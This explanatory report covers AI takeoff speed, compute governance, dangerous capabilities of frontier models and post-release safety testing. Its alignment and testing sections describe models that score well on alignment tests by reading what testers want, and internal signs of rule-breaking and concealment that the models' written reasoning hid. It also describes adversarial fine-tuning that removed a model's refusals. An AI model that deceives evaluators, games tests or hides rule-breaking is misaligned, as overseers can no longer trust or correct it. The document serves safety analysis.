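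Greenblatt agrees that the two kinds of learning differ, but doesn't expect this to change the speed of takeoff much. He thinks people would also benefit from building their own training data for hard tasks, especially if they could share the resulting skill with every copy of themselves. He believes such projects are often a good way to learn and that people do too few of them. He also expects a human-level AI system could learn to run a restaurant without practicing in a simulated one, because the job is easy enough. As systems improve, they should need explicit engineering in fewer of the cases where people manage without it.

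The estimate above supports Greenblatt's view for software, where automated engineering reduces the project to about a week. Byrnes has a stronger case for tissue growth. With automated engineering alone, that project would take 188 days, while a more sample-efficient learner with the same automation would take 66. The learner would still have to wait for the tissue to grow, which limits its advantage to roughly threefold under these assumptions.

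The difference would be much larger in fields where nobody can build a good verifier. People learn to manage a team or negotiate a treaty without one, and a brain-like learner presumably could too. Greenblatt's view therefore depends on how much of the economy, and how many dangerous skills, lie in those fields. It also depends on whether general training gives models enough judgement to learn in them without a special project.

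Both views could be right at different times. AI systems that rely on heavy practice might automate AI research first and then discover a better learning algorithm. Takeoff would then begin as Greenblatt expects and continue more as Byrnes expects.

### Whether controls on computing power would still work

Compute governance means controlling AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. It works best if dangerous systems require a lot of computing power. A June 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, argues that they probably will, because most known ways to reduce the amount of data a system needs use more computation. The post concludes that better algorithms are unlikely to make compute governance irrelevant.

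The post is less confident about the hardware needed to run a model after training. Companies have good reason to make their finished models small, so a human-level model might eventually fit on a gaming GPU even if training it required a data centre. The post expects that such a model could not improve itself much further on that GPU, because serious continual learning takes too much computation.

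Byrnes rejects the main premise and argues that one gaming GPU could train a human-level system. If he is right, controls on data centres would miss the most important projects. The known ways of closing the sample-efficiency gap don't point to a method that needs so little compute, but there could be one that nobody has thought of.

Adapting an existing model is a more immediate problem for compute governance. A full run of TTT-Discover costs about $500, far below what a rule aimed at the largest training runs would cover. Controls on computing power can limit who creates a strong general model, but once its weights are public or stolen, someone could train it for a new purpose on a much smaller budget. This makes protecting the weights as important as controlling access to chips.

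The post also describes a possible benefit of progress that depends on heavy computation. Such progress would probably be uneven, so superhuman programmers might arrive well before agents with lasting memories. That could give people time to use the programmers for safety work. But superhuman programmers could be dangerous even without lasting memories, particularly in cybersecurity.

According to the post, Yarrow Bouchard takes the same gap to mean that human-level AI must be far away, and stresses that nobody knows how to close it. One commenter on the post thinks a fast takeoff may require a breakthrough that is still missing, but adds that companies could scale one up within a year. RL on checkable tasks became central to leading models during 2025, which shows how quickly a new method can spread.

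### Whether data shortages would stop an intelligence explosion

Forethought examines a faster kind of takeoff, a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software more and more quickly without needing many more chips. It divides progress into three phases:

1. **Scaling.** Companies continue much as they do now until AI systems match people at AI research.
2. **Software intelligence explosion.** AI systems inside a data centre rapidly improve their own research ability, including how well they learn.
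3. **Broad deployment.** The improved systems collect data from the rest of the economy and learn thousands of different jobs.

Forethought thinks a shortage of data could cause the most delay in the first phase. Companies have plenty of code to train on, but few records of how good researchers choose what to study. If skills learned through RL don't transfer well, developers may have to build practice tasks for most parts of AI research. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was still well below its human engineers at automated AI research. It has released stronger models since.

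#### Learning techniques that people never wrote about

The second phase begins roughly when an AI company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Forethought expects those systems to still be less sample-efficient than people. In its view, they would match human researchers' progress partly because they had read millions of human-written pages about today's methods.

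This becomes a problem when AI systems invent new methods. A model learns how Transformers work from countless tutorials, discussions and programs, but none exist yet for a method that an AI system has just invented. One paper about it would not help much, because the next model needs many varied examples. Developers would have to generate these examples or find a way for models to learn more from a few documents. Forethought calls this extra work a "paradigm tax".

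Better data also becomes harder to make. Once AI systems surpass the experts who now write examples for them, they will have to create better examples themselves. Forethought thinks they can, because writing a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. It also notes that in many areas companies already use data close to the best that humans can produce. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the difficulty of making better data may have only a small effect.

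Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. It argues that they make every step harder by about the same amount, so progress can still accelerate. The table below illustrates this with invented figures in months.

| Research step | No handicap | Every step takes 50% longer | The handicap doubles at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 18 | 12 |
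| Second | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Third | 3 | 4.5 | 12 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 2.3 | 12 |
| Total | 22.5 | 33.8 | 48 |

Each step still takes half as long as the one before if the handicap is constant, but every step takes the same time if the handicap doubles with each one. A constant handicap seems more plausible for the paradigm tax, since every new method starts with no human-written library. The handicap may even shrink as systems get better at learning from a few documents.

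Computing power could be a more serious obstacle. Some improvements to AI software help only in larger training runs, and Forethought says this could very plausibly prevent an explosion if the number of chips grows slowly. Its optimism about data is therefore not a prediction that an explosion will happen.

#### Learning the rest of the economy

At the end of the second phase, the systems would know a lot about AI research but little about most other jobs. Forethought expects their learning methods to transfer even if their skills don't. AlphaZero's learning method, for example, works for both chess and Go, although a network trained only on chess can't play Go. AI companies could also test a new method on very different kinds of software before using it in the outside world.

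Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months, which would produce more than 300 years of experience. A company may refuse to share data that gives it an advantage, but an AI developer could offer it a large payment or train a model for it alone. Forethought guesses that AI systems would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

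The recordings would be enough for many jobs, but not for those whose results take a long time to appear. A thousand product managers recorded for four months would make thousands of decisions, but the recordings would end before most of the products had succeeded or failed. Older records could supply some of the outcomes, though not always the reasoning behind the decisions that led to them. It seems more believable that AI systems could master processing insurance claims in a year than developing medicines.

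### Dangerous capabilities

#### What extra training did for gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), it tested the effect of extra training. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with good technical skills and perhaps several million dollars of computing power, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

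The extra training substantially improved many of the biology scores, partly because the model stopped refusing harmful requests. It did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 model on one of the four main tests and worse on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, despite training aimed at that skill.

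The gains in cybersecurity were small enough to be noise. The model scored below o3 on every test, and without hints it solved none of the exercises that simulated an attack on a whole network. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, rather than a lack of security knowledge. Giving the model more attempts at each problem didn't help much either. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level security puzzles.

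OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the trained model did not reach OpenAI's High risk level in either field. That level is for models that could significantly add to existing risks of severe harm.

These results fit the condition that a model must already succeed some of the time to learn from practice. The model's general skills were still weak after extensive training in them, and practice in cybersecurity could not make up for that. But the test may understate what a determined attacker could achieve, because Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools.

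A stronger model might also benefit much more from the same practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* placed all the GPT-5.6 models at the High level in both cybersecurity and biology. By September, OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra at the higher Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. OpenAI reports that Astra, without its safeguards, scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. On a harder test of the same skill, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. So although the 2025 study is good evidence about gpt-oss, it is poor evidence that extra training adds little to current models.

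#### Breaking a proposed encryption standard

General models have also done specialist work without an obvious training project for each field. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages that was designed to be safe from quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this attack. The model found it in about 60 hours, using about $100,000 of computation.

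The model found an unexpected symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. For the smallest version, this reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as intended. The designers withdrew HAWK (Wetmore, 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*). Nobody had deployed it, so the attack caused no direct harm.

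Anthropic does not describe any special training in cryptography for this work. Several copies of the model read published research, ran calculations and exchanged messages. One copy dismissed the key idea too early, and another worked out how to use it. The researcher supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised on organising the project.

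The same model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Anthropic's researchers had to push it to keep trying, because it had first concluded that AES was too well studied for it to find a better attack. The model found the improvement in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because a program could run it from start to finish. Even within one field, an AI system may produce results much faster than people can check them.

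AI models have had other successes in cryptography. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on a new set of 191 tasks, five models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes from a harder group.

#### Whether the security skills came from special training

The model may have practised related skills even without a cryptography project. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its abilities came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests instead that Anthropic probably used serious RL on cybersecurity for the first time. This is a reasonable inference, since security tasks have good verifiers, but it is not based on direct evidence.

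Whether dangerous skills require a special project affects how much warning people would get. If they do, a company can decide not to start one, and an inspector can look for signs of one. If the skills come from general training in coding and reasoning, developers may discover them only when they test the finished model, and the first step in the estimate, building tasks for the new field, takes no time.

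#### Designing proteins

OpenAI's work on protein design is a similar case with slower feedback. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes how general models designed proteins using reasoning and code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the laboratory results in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected the candidates for testing.

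Of the 322 GPT-6.2 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, with at least one success for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported a 19% success rate. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but GPT-6.2 was not clearly better than the specialised tool. In another experiment, GPT-6.2 rewrote parts of existing small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions still attached to their targets. That task is easier because the original antibodies already worked.

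In a computer-based test, 43.7% of an internal OpenAI model's designs met the standard, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Laboratory tests would have to confirm the internal model's advantage.

OpenAI says the models generated the designs without calling specialised biology models. Their training may still have included protein tasks, so the result shows that a general system can do specialist work, but not that it learned to do so without practice.

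heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* reports that GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology, did better than the general GPT-5.4 model on six of 11 tasks in a biology benchmark. This is a rough comparison, but if specialisation helped on only about half the tasks, general ability probably already accounted for much of the specialised model's performance.

#### Biological risk

The same general progress raises concerns about misuse. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol scored higher than any earlier model on three of four knowledge tests and did well at protein-design work using other software. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could help with known chemical or biological weapons but had not reached the company's threshold for new ones. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards, the model could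 significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The slowness of laboratory work gives some protection as long as attackers need new experimental results, but much less when they mainly lack knowledge that a model already has.

### Alignment research

AI systems could practise some parts of alignment research the way they practise programming, on tasks that have clear answers and that a computer can run thousands of times. For example, a developer can deliberately train a bad habit into a model and score whether a research tool finds it, or test how many known attacks a monitoring program catches.

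But a tool that finds planted habits may miss ones that arise naturally. It is harder still to measure whether a model would behave well in situations nobody can check. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* distinguishes behaving well where people can check from behaving well for the right reasons, which is more likely to generalise. According to the same essay, people can still understand what current models do by reading their work directly. That will become harder as the work gets longer and more difficult.

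Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, complained in an online discussion that many alignment proposals include a step that depends on a model generalising well for unexplained reasons. For example, developers might train a model on questions whose answers they can check and hope it also behaves well on those they can't. Gao thinks researchers should avoid such a step, or test it and understand it properly.

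A reply in that discussion went further, arguing that nothing currently easy to measure tracks general alignment. High scores in maths and coding require real ability, and even cheating a good verifier takes skill. But a capable model can score well on alignment by understanding what its testers want, even if it doesn't care about those things. The reply added that models tend to correct mistakes in their abilities, because the mistakes get in the way of their own goals. For example, a model that has learned a false rule about logarithms will notice when its bridge design fails. But if it has learned to flatter people, it may see no reason to stop, because flattery conflicts only with its developers' goals.

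This is a good argument against relying on a single alignment score, but it doesn't show that measurement is useless. A model that fails a simple honesty test still has a problem worth fixing. Many narrow tests together could make bad motives harder to hide, although a sufficiently capable model might recognise all of them.

Some safety benchmarks may measure general ability instead of safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes a way to check this, by measuring how closely safety benchmark scores correlate with general ability and training computation across many models. An automated researcher trained on a benchmark that mostly tracks ability could raise its score by making models more capable, without making progress on the safety problem.

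#### Checking would limit the pace

The AES result suggests that if AI systems produced alignment research in large amounts, most of the methods that passed an automatic test might not work. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 methods, of which 20 work, and the test approves 95% of those 20 and 5% of the other 980. It would approve 19 methods that work and 49 that don't, so only about 28% of the approved methods would work.

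If each approved method took two researchers a month to check, as the AES attack nearly did, checking all 68 would take about 11 years of one person's time. Generating methods faster wouldn't help on its own. AI systems could do some of the checking, but people would first need good reason to trust those systems, and finding it is part of the problem they are trying to solve.

Better sample efficiency could help with alignment by giving people more time to check each training example. With 1,000 hours, experts could spend 36 seconds on each of 100,000 examples, or an hour on each of 1,000. A model that learned from the smaller set would be less likely to pick up a mistake that nobody had noticed. But better sample efficiency would also let it learn dangerous skills from fewer examples.

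AI systems will probably master the engineering side of alignment research fairly quickly. They could soon write experiments, train bad habits into models on purpose and build monitoring tools. It is much harder to predict when they could reliably judge whether a method would work on a more capable model, because that model may not exist yet. Once it exists and the method can be tested on it, a failure could be dangerous.

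### Safety tests after release

A safety test done once at release describes only the version tested. If the model keeps learning, or someone trains it further, the result can become out of date even if no one announces a new model.

Cursor can update Composer about every five hours. A general model updated this often would go through about 200 versions in the 42 days between Mythos Preview's first internal use and its system card. SecureBio had access to another model for seven days in April 2026, which would cover about 34 versions at that rate. Most small updates would change very little, but their effects could add up.

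Performance on dangerous tasks has already improved between official releases. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that, in updated results from the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos completed a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed that attack. The article says such gains can occur within one version of a model as well as between versions.

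Short tests can also miss problems that are already present. Anthropic introduced 24 hours of alignment testing before its staff could use Mythos Preview in tools that let it act. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card, about 12 sets of tests run at the same time found no sign of consistent misaligned goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviours. Tools that examine a model's internal activity often found signs of rule-breaking or concealment even when its written reasoning showed none. Retesting only what the model says and does could therefore miss a harmful change.

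OpenAI's gpt-oss model card gives a rule of thumb for open-weight models that addresses part of this problem. It says that a rigorous risk assessment should cover the changes an attacker could realistically make, including further training. This means testing what the model could do after those changes, as well as how it behaves at release. The rule makes particular sense for open weights because a company can't recall them after people have downloaded copies.

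The same approach would help with models that learn during deployment. Suppose a company treats a score of 50 on some test as dangerous. Its model scores 40, but deliberate practice in that field raises a copy of the model to 46, which leaves a margin of 4 points. If ordinary updates could add one point a week, the company should repeat the full test within four weeks. It could also run smaller tests after every update, and repeat the full test early if scores rose faster than expected.

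A company that kept separate model weights for each customer could not test every version thoroughly. It could instead test the learning process by giving sample copies the kinds of experience that might make them dangerous, including practice tasks and dishonest feedback. It could then limit how much any copy may change before retesting it.

No test at release can fully account for better training methods that researchers discover later. If a new method let models learn a field from a tenth of the data, it could make old open weights more dangerous. The 2025 gpt-oss study relied on OpenAI's best training methods at the time, so a large improvement in sample efficiency would be a reason to repeat it, even though the weights had not changed.
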